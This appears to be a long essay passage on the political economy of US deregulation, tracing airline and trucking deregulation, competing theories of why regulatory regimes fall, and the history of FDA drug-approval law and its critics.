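Carter made deregulation a theme of his 1976 campaign, using the Kennedy report as an example. As president he appointed Kahn, a Cornell economist, to chair the Board in the summer of 1977. Kahn had not arrived determined to abolish the controls. In *After Airline Deregulation and Alfred E. Kahn*, Rose credits his grasp of economic principles with giving him the confidence to push for deregulation soon after taking the job. Elizabeth Bailey, also an economist, joined him as a Board member, Levine came as a senior official, and Roach returned to the agency.

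Kahn's Board began with changes that the existing statute allowed. It shifted the burden of proof from airlines that wanted new routes to those who objected, by announcing what it intended to permit and asking objectors to "show cause" why it should not. It used this method to open routes to underused airports such as Newark and Baltimore, where both the airlines and the cities stood to gain. It also let airlines sell up to 35 percent of their seats at discounts that would fill planes at quiet times.

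Bailey explains that the Board let airlines lower fares before it let them raise fares, so that Congress would see travellers benefit first. American introduced its "Super Saver" fares in 1977 for passengers who booked well ahead and stayed at least a week. Fares fell and traffic grew, and profits also rose because few new airlines had had time to enter. Breyer recalled that politicians thought they had "found nirvana". High profits with low fares could not last once new airlines could enter freely, so in that respect the results made Congress too optimistic. But they did disprove the claim that lower fares would quickly ruin the industry.

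### Air cargo goes first

Air cargo was another trial. The Board had confined specialist cargo airlines to routes dating from the 1940s and early 1950s, partly to protect passenger airlines that carried freight under the cabin floor. Federal Express could operate without a full certificate only if its planes carried at most 7,500 pounds, while a Boeing 727 could carry 40,000. When Federal Express asked in 1975 to fly five larger aircraft, the Board refused, so the company flew several small jets at once on its busiest routes.

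By 1977 a general reform bill had stalled over its passenger provisions. The cargo airlines supported deregulation, and the passenger airlines were too busy with their own part of the bill to resist. Cannon separated the cargo provisions from the bill, and Carter signed them into law that November. Bailey uses James Q. Wilson's term "client politics" for this case, in which the organised beneficiaries asked for a rule to end.

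Federal Express's share price rose from $9.16 in October to $34.75 in December, and its shipments grew 38 percent in 1978, compared with 15 percent the year before. Cities that had lost cargo flights gained the most new service. This was weak evidence that deregulation worked. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, Congress had less than a year of results before it voted on the passenger bill, and the Board had dropped many of the reporting requirements that would have let economists compare freight prices. But the chaos opponents had predicted did not come, and Bailey thinks the experience made the passenger bill much easier to pass.

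### The 1978 act

Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. It ended the Board's control over routes by the end of 1981 and over fares by January 1983, and it closed the Board at the start of 1985. Elliott Levitas, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, had added the closing date in the House. Congress let this sunset clause take effect on schedule, and the Board's remaining work on small communities and international routes went to the Department of Transportation.

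The act also barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes or services, so California could not have reimposed the controls its commission had held over PSA.

Safety regulation stayed with the FAA. Opponents had argued that airlines under pressure to cut fares would skimp on maintenance, and Barnum admitted that reformers found this hard to answer in advance. They could at least say that airlines would face the same safety rules and inspectors as before. Borenstein and Rose, citing several later studies, report little evidence that economic deregulation affected safety. Keeping economic and safety regulation separate was essential to the bargain, because the case against the CAB was based on the cost of fixed prices and closed markets and gave no reason to oppose aircraft inspections.

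### Fares, mergers and lost flights

Borenstein and Rose find that the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before deregulation in 1978 and by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after. Supporters of deregulation often point out that fares have fallen by half since the 1970s after adjusting for inflation, but that overstates what the reform achieved because fares were already falling.

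They therefore compare actual fares with those the Board's old formula would have set, which the Department of Transportation still calculates. In 2011 actual fares were about 26 percent lower, a benefit to travellers of roughly $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes that planes are 55 percent full, and by 2011 they were 83 percent full. If 80 percent of a flight's cost doesn't depend on the number of passengers, spreading that cost over 51 percent more passengers lowers the formula fare by 27 percent, which is enough to eliminate the whole gain.

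That adjustment is probably too harsh. It assumes planes would have been full under the old system, although airlines under the Board responded to high fares by adding flights, which left more seats empty. The formula also includes efficiency gains that competition may have caused, which would make the measured benefit too small. However, average coach fares were already about 15 percent below the formula in 1977, and allowing for that would remove around half of the estimated gain. Travellers as a group have probably benefited, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The benefits were also uneven, since nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare for their route.

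The reformers' predictions about the industry's structure were much less accurate. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 that flew jets under the old system. Between 1984 and 1987, 48 airlines left the industry through merger or failure. Of the newcomers that began interstate service by 1984, only two were still flying in the early 2010s. Airlines also rebuilt their networks around hubs, large airports where passengers change planes, and a single airline often came to dominate each hub. Through the 1980s and 1990s, fares at such airports were typically about 20 percent higher.

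Kahn later conceded that he and others had been "misled by the apparent lack of evidence of economies of scale". The mistake is understandable, because economists had studied airlines whose routes the Board had drawn one at a time, and no airline had been free to build a national hub network. The California airlines flew simple routes between a few cities, so they could not have revealed the advantage of such a network either. Their low fares were good evidence about fares, but economists had much less evidence for predicting how a whole industry would reorganise itself.

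Ganesh Sitaraman told a Senate subcommittee that these errors had discredited the case for deregulation (*Written Testimony of Ganesh Sitaraman*, 2025). The four largest airlines' share of traffic rose from 51 percent in 1977 to 68 percent in 2024–25. New Haven and Toledo have lost all daily flights by major airlines, and Cheyenne, Wyoming, guarantees an airline a minimum income to keep its service. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia publicly apologised for voting for the act because airlines had left his state and fares there had risen sharply.

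Reason Foundation's *Re-regulating airlines won't help air travelers* responds to an earlier version of Sitaraman's argument. It attributes Toledo's loss to the decline of the city's industries and to the large Detroit airport a short drive away, and argues that requiring airlines to serve shrinking cities would take flights from growing ones. It also cites Borenstein and Rose's finding that the number of city pairs with nonstop flights rose by more than 60 percent between 1984 and 2011.

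On competition, the two sides partly measure different things. Passengers care how many airlines fly their route, and a few large airlines can compete on many routes. Borenstein and Rose use an index that equals 1 when a single airline has all the traffic on a route. Its average fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986 and was about 0.46 from 2008 to 2011. By that measure, passengers had somewhat more choice than in 1980, even though the national market had fewer airlines. Those figures predate the 2013 merger of American and US Airways. Sitaraman has a stronger case about small cities, because lower average fares do little for people who have lost their flights.

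### Why Congress did not bring the controls back

The disappointments of the 1980s gave Congress reasons to reconsider, and several members regretted their votes. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik uses airline deregulation as one of his cases to examine why some reforms last after enthusiasm for them fades while others are quietly undone. He argues that lasting reforms destroy the old "policy subsystem", the established group of officials, legislators and interest groups that ran the policy, and give the groups that emerge afterwards reasons to keep the new arrangement. Market competition can speed this up by ruining some firms and creating others.

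After the Board closed, a struggling airline could no longer ask a sympathetic regulator for a fare increase or a profitable new route, and anyone who wanted the old controls back had to persuade Congress to create a new agency. The airlines also no longer agreed on what they wanted. Levine, as Bailey reports, attributes the failure of re-regulation partly to the split between the older airlines and low-cost rivals such as Southwest, which would have lost most from limits on entry. Low-cost airlines' share of the market grew from a few percent in 1980 to nearly 30 percent by 2007. The older airlines had spent heavily on hubs and loyalty programmes that would have made little sense under the old route system.

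Lower fares alone may have protected the reform, and we can't tell from one industry how much each cause contributed. But what Congress did in later crises fits Patashnik's account. After the attacks of September 2001 and again during the COVID-19 pandemic, the airlines needed rescue, as they had in the 1930s. Both times Congress gave them money without bringing back the old controls on fares and entry. In 2020, however, it let the Department of Transportation temporarily require airlines that took aid to keep serving places they already served.

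Some regulation returned to address particular abuses. From 1984 to 2004, federal rules governed how the computer systems used by travel agents displayed flights, because the airlines that owned those systems could list their own flights first. Congress had meant to end the subsidies for small communities in the 1980s, but they survive because the towns that receive them have representatives who defend them.

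In 2025, even Sitaraman did not ask the Senate to restore the Board. He proposed limits on any one airline's share of a large airport, minimum seat sizes, and a draft in which the four biggest airlines would take turns choosing neglected cities that they would have to serve at preset fares.

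## Trucking, and the dispute over why these regimes fell

Trucking deregulation is harder to explain than airline deregulation. By the 1970s federal control earned the airlines only modest profits, but it still made trucking firms and their drivers much better off than competition would have, and both groups fought to keep it. Congress removed most of the controls anyway in 1980, less than two years after it passed the airline act. Economists and political scientists have argued ever since about why such well-organised groups lost.

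### Certificates that firms could buy and sell

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, let them charge more to carry valuable goods than cheap ones. In the 1920s trucks began to take the valuable goods. The Depression intensified this competition because unemployed people could buy a cheap second-hand truck and start hauling. Benson (2002), in *Regulatory Disequilibrium and Inefficiency*, describes how the railways asked Congress to put trucks under the ICC as well. Established trucking firms supported the request because the newcomers were taking their business too. Congress agreed, and passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1935.

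As with the airlines, firms already in business received certificates, and new ones had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required their service. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the ICC turned an applicant down if an existing trucker said it would like to carry the goods, even when nobody was offering the service at the time. The number of interstate trucking firms fell from about 26,000 in 1940 to 15,138 in 1972, largely because firms that wanted to grow bought other firms for their certificates.

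Each certificate specified the goods a firm could carry and the route it had to take. A firm with the right to run from Cleveland to Buffalo might buy another firm's right to run from Buffalo to Pittsburgh. The buyer's trucks then had to carry freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter. Many trucks came home empty because their owners had no right to carry anything on the return trip.

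The average certificate sold for about $89,000 between 1967 and 1971. *An Elephants' Graveyard* (Langlois, 2021) puts the mid-1970s price at around half a million 1982 dollars. A certificate came with no trucks or depots, so buyers were paying for the extra profit they expected to make because the ICC kept competitors out.

Truckers also had to file every rate with the ICC thirty days in advance, and if a competitor objected, the ICC normally suspended the rate while it investigated. In 1948 Congress overrode President Harry Truman's veto and exempted truckers from the antitrust laws, which let them meet in regional "rate bureaus" and agree on what to charge. In most other industries this would have been illegal price-fixing.

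An exemption for farm products gave economists a natural experiment like the one California's airlines provided. Exempt goods travelled at rates 20 to 40 percent lower than the same goods under ICC control. The regulated rate for cooked poultry was nearly 50 percent above the unregulated rate for fresh poultry, though cooked poultry can't be much harder to carry.

The railways had wanted protection from trucks, but the ICC soon favoured the trucks. In one well-known case, it had to decide who could offer the lowest rate for carrying ingot moulds from Pennsylvania to Kentucky. Carrying a ton added about $4.69 to a railway's costs, while sending it by truck and barge cost $5.19. But the ICC also counted a share of the railway's spending on its own track, which raised the railway's figure to $7.59. It counted almost nothing for government-built roads and waterways, so the truck and barge got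 the business.

### How owners and drivers shared the rents

The Teamsters, the drivers' union, took a large part of the rents from regulation. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, reports that in the decade before reform, union drivers at regulated firms earned 50 percent more than nonunion truck drivers and 13 percent more than union members in other blue-collar jobs.

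Langlois estimates the total rents at about 15 percent of the industry's revenue. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, reports that all the operating rights were worth 15 to 20 percent of one year's revenue. At a 10 percent return, an asset of that value would bring its owners no more than 2 percent of revenue a year. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the rent went to the drivers, and an explanation of why regulation fell based only on the owners' profits will understate how much its defenders had to lose.

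### From a dead proposal to the 1980 act

President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for less regulation of freight in 1962, but the bill never left committee. A second attempt failed in 1970–71, when the economist Sam Peltzman was on President Richard Nixon's economic staff. He describes what he saw in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022). The truckers and the Teamsters lobbied hard against reform, while the railways and the shippers (the businesses that send freight) hardly lobbied, although they stood to gain. The Republican leader in the House then called a meeting and explained that most members had some truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts. He wanted the project killed, and the White House dropped it.

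That leader was Gerald Ford, who as president in 1975 told another economist that transport deregulation was now the highest priority and that he wanted a bill within eighteen months. Peltzman's explanation is "same man, different times". Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable. The Penn Central railway had gone bankrupt in 1970, and its government-owned successor, Conrail, was costing Congress billions, which made all freight regulation look expensive.

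Ford appointed several commissioners to the ICC who favoured competition, and Carter appointed more. In 1978 and early 1979 the commissioners issued many decisions in quick succession that made it easier to enter the industry and harder to fix prices. Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994), in *Economic Regulation*, call the change "cataclysmic" because the ICC had defended detailed control until the end, while the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had begun to loosen its rules under Ford.

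While the ICC was defending the old system, the truckers' allies in Congress only needed to block bills. Once the ICC began dismantling that system after the appointments, Langlois explains, they needed a new law to stop it. Econlib's account suggests that this change was probably what finally forced Congress to act.

By then the coalition for reform included large shippers such as Sears and DuPont, small businesses, consumer groups, and independent drivers whom the certificates kept out of regulated markets. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, opposed reform, but some of its members, which ran trucks only for their own goods or under contract to particular customers, welcomed looser rules.

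Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on trucking in 1977, as he had on the airlines. In June 1979 he and Carter sent Congress a bill. Carter complained that "too many trucks are rattling back and forth empty" and threatened to veto anything too weak. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980, which Carter signed on 1 July, made certificates much easier to get and removed most limits on goods and routes. It also let truckers raise or lower a rate by 15 percent without facing a challenge.

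The truckers and Teamsters did win the survival of the ICC, which still required truckers to file their rates, and some joint rate-setting remained legal. Most states also kept their own controls on trucking within their borders. Under Texas's controls, shipping jeans from El Paso to Dallas cost about 40 percent more than shipping them from Taiwan to Dallas. Congress preempted state control of truckers' prices and routes in 1994 and abolished the ICC at the end of 1995. The Surface Transportation Board took over the ICC's remaining work, mainly regulating the rates railways charged customers who had no good alternative.

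### Who lost

Firms that had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a certificate soon found it was worthless. The number of licensed truckers rose from about 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990.

Shippers gained, but some of the gain would have come without deregulation, as it would have for air travellers. Rose reports that what common carriers, the truckers that served the general public, earned for moving a ton one mile fell by about 2.4 percent a year after inflation, both from 1970 to 1978 and from 1978 to 1984. For truckers working under contract, the yearly fall accelerated from 1.4 percent to about 5 percent, which is stronger evidence that deregulation had a large effect. A study of Florida, which ended its own trucking controls in 1980, found that rates fell 15 percent after allowing for fuel prices and the type of shipment. Small shippers generally gained less than large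 ones.

Union drivers lost the most. Their wage advantage over nonunion drivers fell from 50 percent to 27 percent, and their real wages fell by 20 percent between 1973–75 and 1983–85, after Rose adjusted for differences between workers. Rose estimates the union wage losses from deregulation at $990 million to $1.8 billion. The union share of the trucking workforce dropped from around 60 percent in the late 1970s to 28 percent in 1985. The recession of 1981–82 also weakened the union's position, but it does not easily explain why union drivers' wages fell so much relative to those of nonunion drivers in the same industry.

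Competition from new nonunion firms probably caused most of union drivers' losses. Wages at the new firms were 25 to 35 percent lower, and wages made up about 60 percent of a trucking firm's costs. Total employment in trucking doesn't seem to have fallen, so part of what union drivers lost went to people the old system had kept out of these jobs. Congress deregulated most railway prices in the same year, but few nonunion railways appeared, and railway workers' real hourly pay rose by 20 percent between 1975 and 1985 while the number of jobs shrank.

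### The economic theory of regulation

In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can forbid others to compete with a firm, which no firm can do for itself. Firms have enough at stake to organise for this help, while each customer has too little at stake even to learn about the issue, so politicians who need votes and money side with the firms. Stigler thought this was the rule, but James Q. Wilson later treated such client politics as one of four kinds of politics.

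Peltzman generalized the theory in 1976 by assuming that politicians seek support from several groups at once. Suppose an industry charges the price that brings it the most profit. A small price cut would barely reduce that profit but would please customers, so a politician who wants support from both groups will set the price somewhat lower. The industry then earns less than it would as a monopoly, but more than it would under competition.

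Joskow and colleagues use the theory to predict that price controls will be common in industries that would otherwise be competitive, because firms there gain the most from blocking competition. They also predict that organised customers will get cheap service at the expense of unorganised ones, and that controls will end only when the organised groups that benefit from them no longer find them worth having.

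Trucking before 1975 fits this well. The industry was naturally competitive, the ICC restricted entry, and farm shippers had an exemption. But the railways, which did as much as anyone to obtain the 1935 act, gained little from it in the end, so the groups that obtain a regulation do not always keep its benefits.

### Ideas against interests

The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk thought the events of the late 1970s refuted Stigler's theory. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), they pointed out that the most active and powerful organised interests opposed reform and lost. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* quotes their conclusion that by the end of the decade "capture was nowhere in sight". They gave much of the credit for reform to economists' research and to the politicians and commissioners who acted on it.

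*The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman, 1989) reassessed the theory after these changes. On this view, a regime falls when its rents are used up or it becomes too costly to maintain. Firms may spend the rents competing in ways the regulator can't control, as the airlines did by adding flights. Competitors outside the rules may take the customers who used to pay for the rents. Or the customers may organise too, leaving no one to overcharge.

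The two industries and the railways differed in ways that help to test these explanations.

| | Airlines | Trucking | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits under regulation | Modest | High | Very low |
| Most firms | Against reform | Against reform | For reform |
| Unions | Against | Against | Against |
| Organised customers | Few | Many, for reform | Divided |
| Where reform began | The CAB | The ICC | Congress |

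Peltzman's explanation fits the railways best. They earned an average return of 2.2 percent in the early 1970s and asked to be deregulated.

The theory works less well for the airlines. Empty seats had used up most of their rents, but their returns were below the Board's target by the late 1960s, about ten years before Congress acted, and most airlines still opposed the bill. Peltzman's later essay suggests that firms might defend a system that no longer pays because they have spent years learning to deal with one regulator, and that knowledge would be useless without it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an industry's resistance no longer shows that it has rents to protect. McDonnell explains the timing better. The CAB's efforts to restore profits in the early 1970s, such as its refusal to consider new airlines, were so plainly protectionist that the agency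 became a liability to elected officials.

Derthick and Quirk can explain why the airline reforms so closely resembled economists' proposals, but they also have trouble explaining the timing. Joskow and colleagues note that the main critical studies of airlines and trucking came out more than fifteen years before Congress acted. Derthick and Quirk observe that politicians in a crisis pick from existing proposals, which fits the inflation of the 1970s. But as Joskow and colleagues point out about a similar theory, nearly any policy change would appear to confirm it, since every policy was somebody's idea.

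Peltzman's theory fails most clearly in trucking. The certificates were still selling for large sums in the 1970s and union drivers still earned far more than others, so the rents had not run out. Noll, who had discussed Peltzman's 1989 paper when it appeared, reports in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* (1996) that Peltzman himself concluded that the theory did not adequately explain trucking.

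Crandall tries to defend the theory by arguing that Congress ended controls only where the owners' rents were small. He estimates that trucking reform took perhaps $400 million from owners. Television stations and merchant shipping had much more to lose, and Congress left their protections in place. But this argument gives too little weight to the drivers. Before Congress voted, the ICC had predicted that deregulation would cut truckers' wages by 21 percent in five years, so members knew the reform would hurt a powerful union. Crandall replies that unions had been losing members for decades and that the Teamsters had poor standing with the rest of the labour movement. That may well be true, but then the outcome depended on the defenders' political weakness at least as much as on the size of the rents.

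The number of organised customers might also explain trucking deregulation. Noll describes a version of the theory in which politicians side with a united group against a divided one, and by 1979 many shippers wanted reform while the truckers' association was split. But shippers had hardly lobbied in 1971. Altshuler says in *The politics of deregulation* that businesses that disliked the rules had sought special relief because they thought an attack on the whole system was hopeless. The shippers' coalition seems to have grown after presidents and commissioners showed that reform was possible, which supports Derthick and Quirk's emphasis on leadership.

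If good evidence were enough, more states should have followed Washington, since state officials had access to the same research and could see the results of the federal reform. But Teske, Best and Mintrom (1994), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation and Trucking Deregulation*, found that truckers still captured most state regulators a decade after the 1980 act. Reform probably also required someone with the power to appoint regulators and a reason to use it, and inflation gave two presidents that reason in the 1970s. Ronald Reagan's free-market views cannot explain the two laws, because Carter signed both.

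Peltzman himself wrote in the 2022 collection that "we lack a good theory of regulatory entry and exit". He thinks Stigler's logic explains how regulators behave once they are in place much better than it explains why regulation begins or ends.

### Why the wave slowed

Congress continued to loosen economic controls in the early 1980s, including those on banks and cable television, but by the middle of the decade major reforms were becoming rare. Noll attributes the slowdown partly to the kind of reform that remained. The early reformers had wanted to abolish controls in industries that could plainly support competition. Most of the later proposals would have changed how agencies worked, for instance by making them weigh costs against benefits or letting new firms connect to a local telephone monopoly's network. Economists saw such changes as ways to make regulation more efficient, but politicians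 knew that procedures also affect who benefits, and they were reluctant to give up that influence.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, for example, promoted competition in local telephone service, but it also created a complicated new layer of state and federal rules and a loosely defined promise to subsidise service in areas that are expensive to serve. Noll thought that tight budgets also made regulation more attractive to Congress, which could use it to deliver favours that no longer fit in the budget. Growing enthusiasm for giving power to the states slowed reform further, since a state can use its rules to make people in other states pay more.

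Noll also blames economists. In the 1970s they nearly all agreed about airlines and trucking, but by the 1990s many were working as paid consultants. Politicians who saw capable economists on both sides of every dispute had less reason to trust any of them. The effect of this is hard to measure, and falling inflation may have mattered as much. Consumer price inflation fell from more than 13 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983, so presidents no longer needed to find industries whose prices they could bring down.

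### Why reformers mostly left safety rules alone

Between 1970 and 1980 Congress passed major laws on air and water pollution, workplace safety, consumer products and toxic waste. Most of them came through the 1980s intact, and in 1990 Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act. Even in trucking, Congress passed new safety laws in 1984 and 1986, which included national standards for commercial driving licences.

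Altshuler's explanation is that most of the public wanted more protection of health, safety and the environment, and no comparable group wanted more competition. Safety rules therefore had public support from the start. Economic controls depended on the industries that benefited from them, so they were more vulnerable once those industries lost influence. Altshuler adds that conservatives in the 1970s disliked the new safety and environmental rules more than they disliked price controls. But the price controls fell, and they were the only ones consumer groups would help conservatives oppose.

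The economists' arguments were different as well. Some had attacked safety rules, as Peltzman did in a 1973 study of drug approval. But the consensus Noll describes was that governments should rely less on detailed technical standards and more on financial incentives, such as pollution permits that firms can trade. A regulator would still decide how much pollution to allow, so Congress would have kept environmental regulation even if it had followed the economists' advice completely.

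Crandall argues that environmental rules also survived because they created rents. In 1977 Congress required new coal-burning power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This protected high-sulphur coal mines in the East and Midwest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the strictest version of the rule would raise electricity prices by 11 to 12 percent in Texas and its neighbours, but by less than 5 percent around the Great Lakes. The strictest version would also have led to slightly more pollution than a weaker one, because power companies would have had a reason to keep their old, dirty plants running. The EPA chose the weaker rule, over the objections of environmentalists.

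Crandall predicted that such rents would make environmental laws very hard to change, however good the evidence against them. He admitted that he had less evidence of rents in most other safety programmes. Public support probably explains those programmes better.

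## Drug approval: a strict rule that survived its critics

Sam Peltzman, whose theory of regulation fitted trucking badly, also criticized safety rules. In 1973, when the economic case against airline price control was nearly complete, he estimated that American drug law did consumers more harm than good. The law requires pre-market approval, so nobody may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it acceptable. Congress voted in 1978 to end the airline controls. It has loosened the drug approval requirement several times since 1973 but has never repealed it.

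### Two disasters and two waiting bills

A 1906 law let the government act against mislabelled or adulterated medicines, but gave it no power to review a medicine before sale. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* traces reform to a 1933 bill that deadlocked. FDA staff tried to win support with an exhibit of harmful but legal products, and a reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". Manufacturers and advertisers fought the bill. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress still had not acted.

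That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. The company had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and no law required it to test the mixture first. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. *Part II* of the FDA's own history credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug section of the bill and pushing the whole bill through Congress. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938.

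The new law required a manufacturer to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe. If the agency did not object within sixty days, the company could start selling. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman points out two gaps in this system. The FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, and companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

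Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He was mainly concerned with high prices and monopoly, but the hearings also exposed misleading advertising and poor evidence that many drugs worked. By the early summer of 1962, other senators had considerably weakened his bill. In July the press reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously. It became law in October, without Kefauver's proposals on drug patents and prices.

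The thalidomide disaster concerned drug safety, and the 1938 law had already kept the drug off the American market. But the scandal exposed a loophole that let manufacturers distribute unapproved drugs for investigational use. The manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors, about 20,000 patients had taken them, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The disaster had a large effect on when Congress acted but a smaller effect on the content of the new law. The most important new requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with thalidomide and came from the bill that was already pending.

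The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It also required companies to submit a testing plan before giving a drug to people and, with some exceptions, to obtain the patients' consent. The paperwork grew. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

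### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

Peltzman asked whether consumers had gained enough from the effectiveness requirement to outweigh its drawbacks. He used prices and market shares of new and old drugs that treated the same conditions. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have bought too much of a new drug at first and less once they learned how poorly it worked. He compared demand for new drugs soon after their introduction with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs, so the law could not have saved much.

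The costs looked larger. Companies had introduced an average of about 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not sold before) each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the law's effect from other causes, Peltzman modelled the number of new drugs as a response to growth in demand for medicines, and found that the relationship changed after 1962. He then estimated how much consumers lose when they have fewer new drugs to choose from and less information about them. Seidman reports these figures:

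| Effect of the 1962 law | Estimated value per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | $100 million gained |
| Fewer new drugs and less information | $300–400 million lost |
| Less competition, so higher prices | $50 million lost |
| Net effect | $250–350 million lost |

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a friendly profile, adds that Peltzman found the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug. He was more tentative about safety. He thought the law had not prevented many injuries so far or blocked any extraordinary advance. But he thought the country should probably accept a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major drugs sooner.

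The FDA replied at Senate hearings that Gaylord Nelson held in early 1973, partly because the economist Milton Friedman had publicised Peltzman's findings in *Newsweek*. Its officials said the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, a trend Peltzman's model had tried to allow for. They also argued the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that the FDA's list of important drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant fall.

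A more serious problem is that Peltzman's test depends on doctors learning from experience. Seidman observes that they usually can't learn much without large controlled trials, because many patients recover anyway and others would have got worse on any drug. A useless medicine might therefore keep selling, and Peltzman's method would count it as effective. This probably happened. The FDA had to apply the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by the mid-1980s it had judged roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. So Peltzman probably underestimated the law's benefits.

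His estimate of the costs holds up better, though it may be too high. Britain had looser rules in the 1960s, and its output of new drugs relative to research spending also fell, though by less. So the American law probably explains only part of the American decline.

William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors. He concluded that the benefit to Britain of getting useful drugs sooner had outweighed the harm from side effects. The American delay, or "drug lag", was largest for heart and circulation drugs, of which the FDA approved none between 1968 and 1972.

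FDA officials dismissed Peltzman's economics but took Wardell's pharmacology seriously. They reorganised the office responsible, and in 1974 Richard Crout, head of the agency's Bureau of Drugs, told Congress that some drugs available abroad would benefit Americans. Crout still rejected repeal, and Wardell did not want it either. Wardell proposed releasing some drugs earlier to doctors who could monitor them closely.

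### Why the economists won on airlines and lost on drugs

The airline critics and the drug critics were writing in the same years. The airline critics could compare federal regulation with California's, and the drug critics could compare the United States with Britain. Some of the same politicians heard both arguments. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on drug regulation in 1974, shortly before his airline hearings. Ralph Nader, who wanted to abolish the airline regulator, told Kennedy that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the FDA than consumer groups did. Nader and his allies wanted a stricter FDA, so the economists who criticized drug regulation could not form the kind of left–right coalition that later defeated the airline controls.

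Airline passengers could also see how regulation hurt them, since a flight within California cost half as much as a similar one elsewhere. But a patient who died because nobody had developed a certain drug would never know it, and neither would the family. Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name "just one significant drug entity" that Britain had and Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument also concerned drugs that companies had never developed. He did mention practolol, a British heart drug, but within a few years British doctors found that it could damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

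People harmed by an approved drug can testify, and the approval can be traced to a named official. In 1974 the FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said his staff could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, but had given up counting the hearings that criticised approvals. Seidman suspected that Congress favours identifiable victims over statistical ones, and that this produces too much protection in some fields and too little in others. He offered this only as a hypothesis from one case, but it explains why the drug law was easier to defend than its measured benefits would suggest.

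In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2010) argues that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on it. The agency's audiences include patients, doctors, scientists, companies and Congress, and each may value something different, such as caution or technical skill. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, drug disasters contributed both to new laws and to the FDA's standing. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide gave the public a hero to associate with the agency. In Harvard University's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter says people believe that the FDA "has kept them safe" and that it generally "gets it right". Protecting that belief can also make officials cautious, since a visible mistake damages it more than a delay does.

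Reputation is hard to measure separately from the power it is supposed to explain. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, admires Carpenter's history but finds it less helpful on what motivates regulators. Still, the contrast between the FDA and the Civil Aeronautics Board supports Carpenter. Some of the board's own staff recommended ending most of its work, whereas FDA officials admitted in 1974 that the standards caused delays and went on defending them.

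Drug companies also came to value approval. Doctors can't easily check what a manufacturer says about a drug, so an FDA decision makes the claim believable and helps the drug sell. The cost of trials also keeps out smaller competitors, as Peltzman's own estimate of higher prices implies. Firms that have already paid for the staff and expertise have less reason to want the requirement removed, much as Noll and Owen observed of pollution control. The companies still feared the agency. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* opens with a story about Kirk Raab, later president of the biotechnology company Genentech. An armed soldier once stopped him from boarding a plane in Brazil, and Raab used to tell the story to explain how a drug company should think of the FDA.

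### Faster approval under the same law

AIDS changed the politics of slow drug approval because the victims of delay were now identifiable. Thousands of young people knew that they would probably die within a few years and that companies were testing drugs that might help them. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The agency had already begun to let some seriously ill patients take drugs that were still in trials, and it expanded this access in the following years. Most of the activists wanted a faster FDA and a say in how researchers designed trials. But in 1994 one activist organization, the Treatment Action Group, urged the agency to demand a larger trial before granting quick approval to a new type of HIV drug, because patients needed to know whether it worked.

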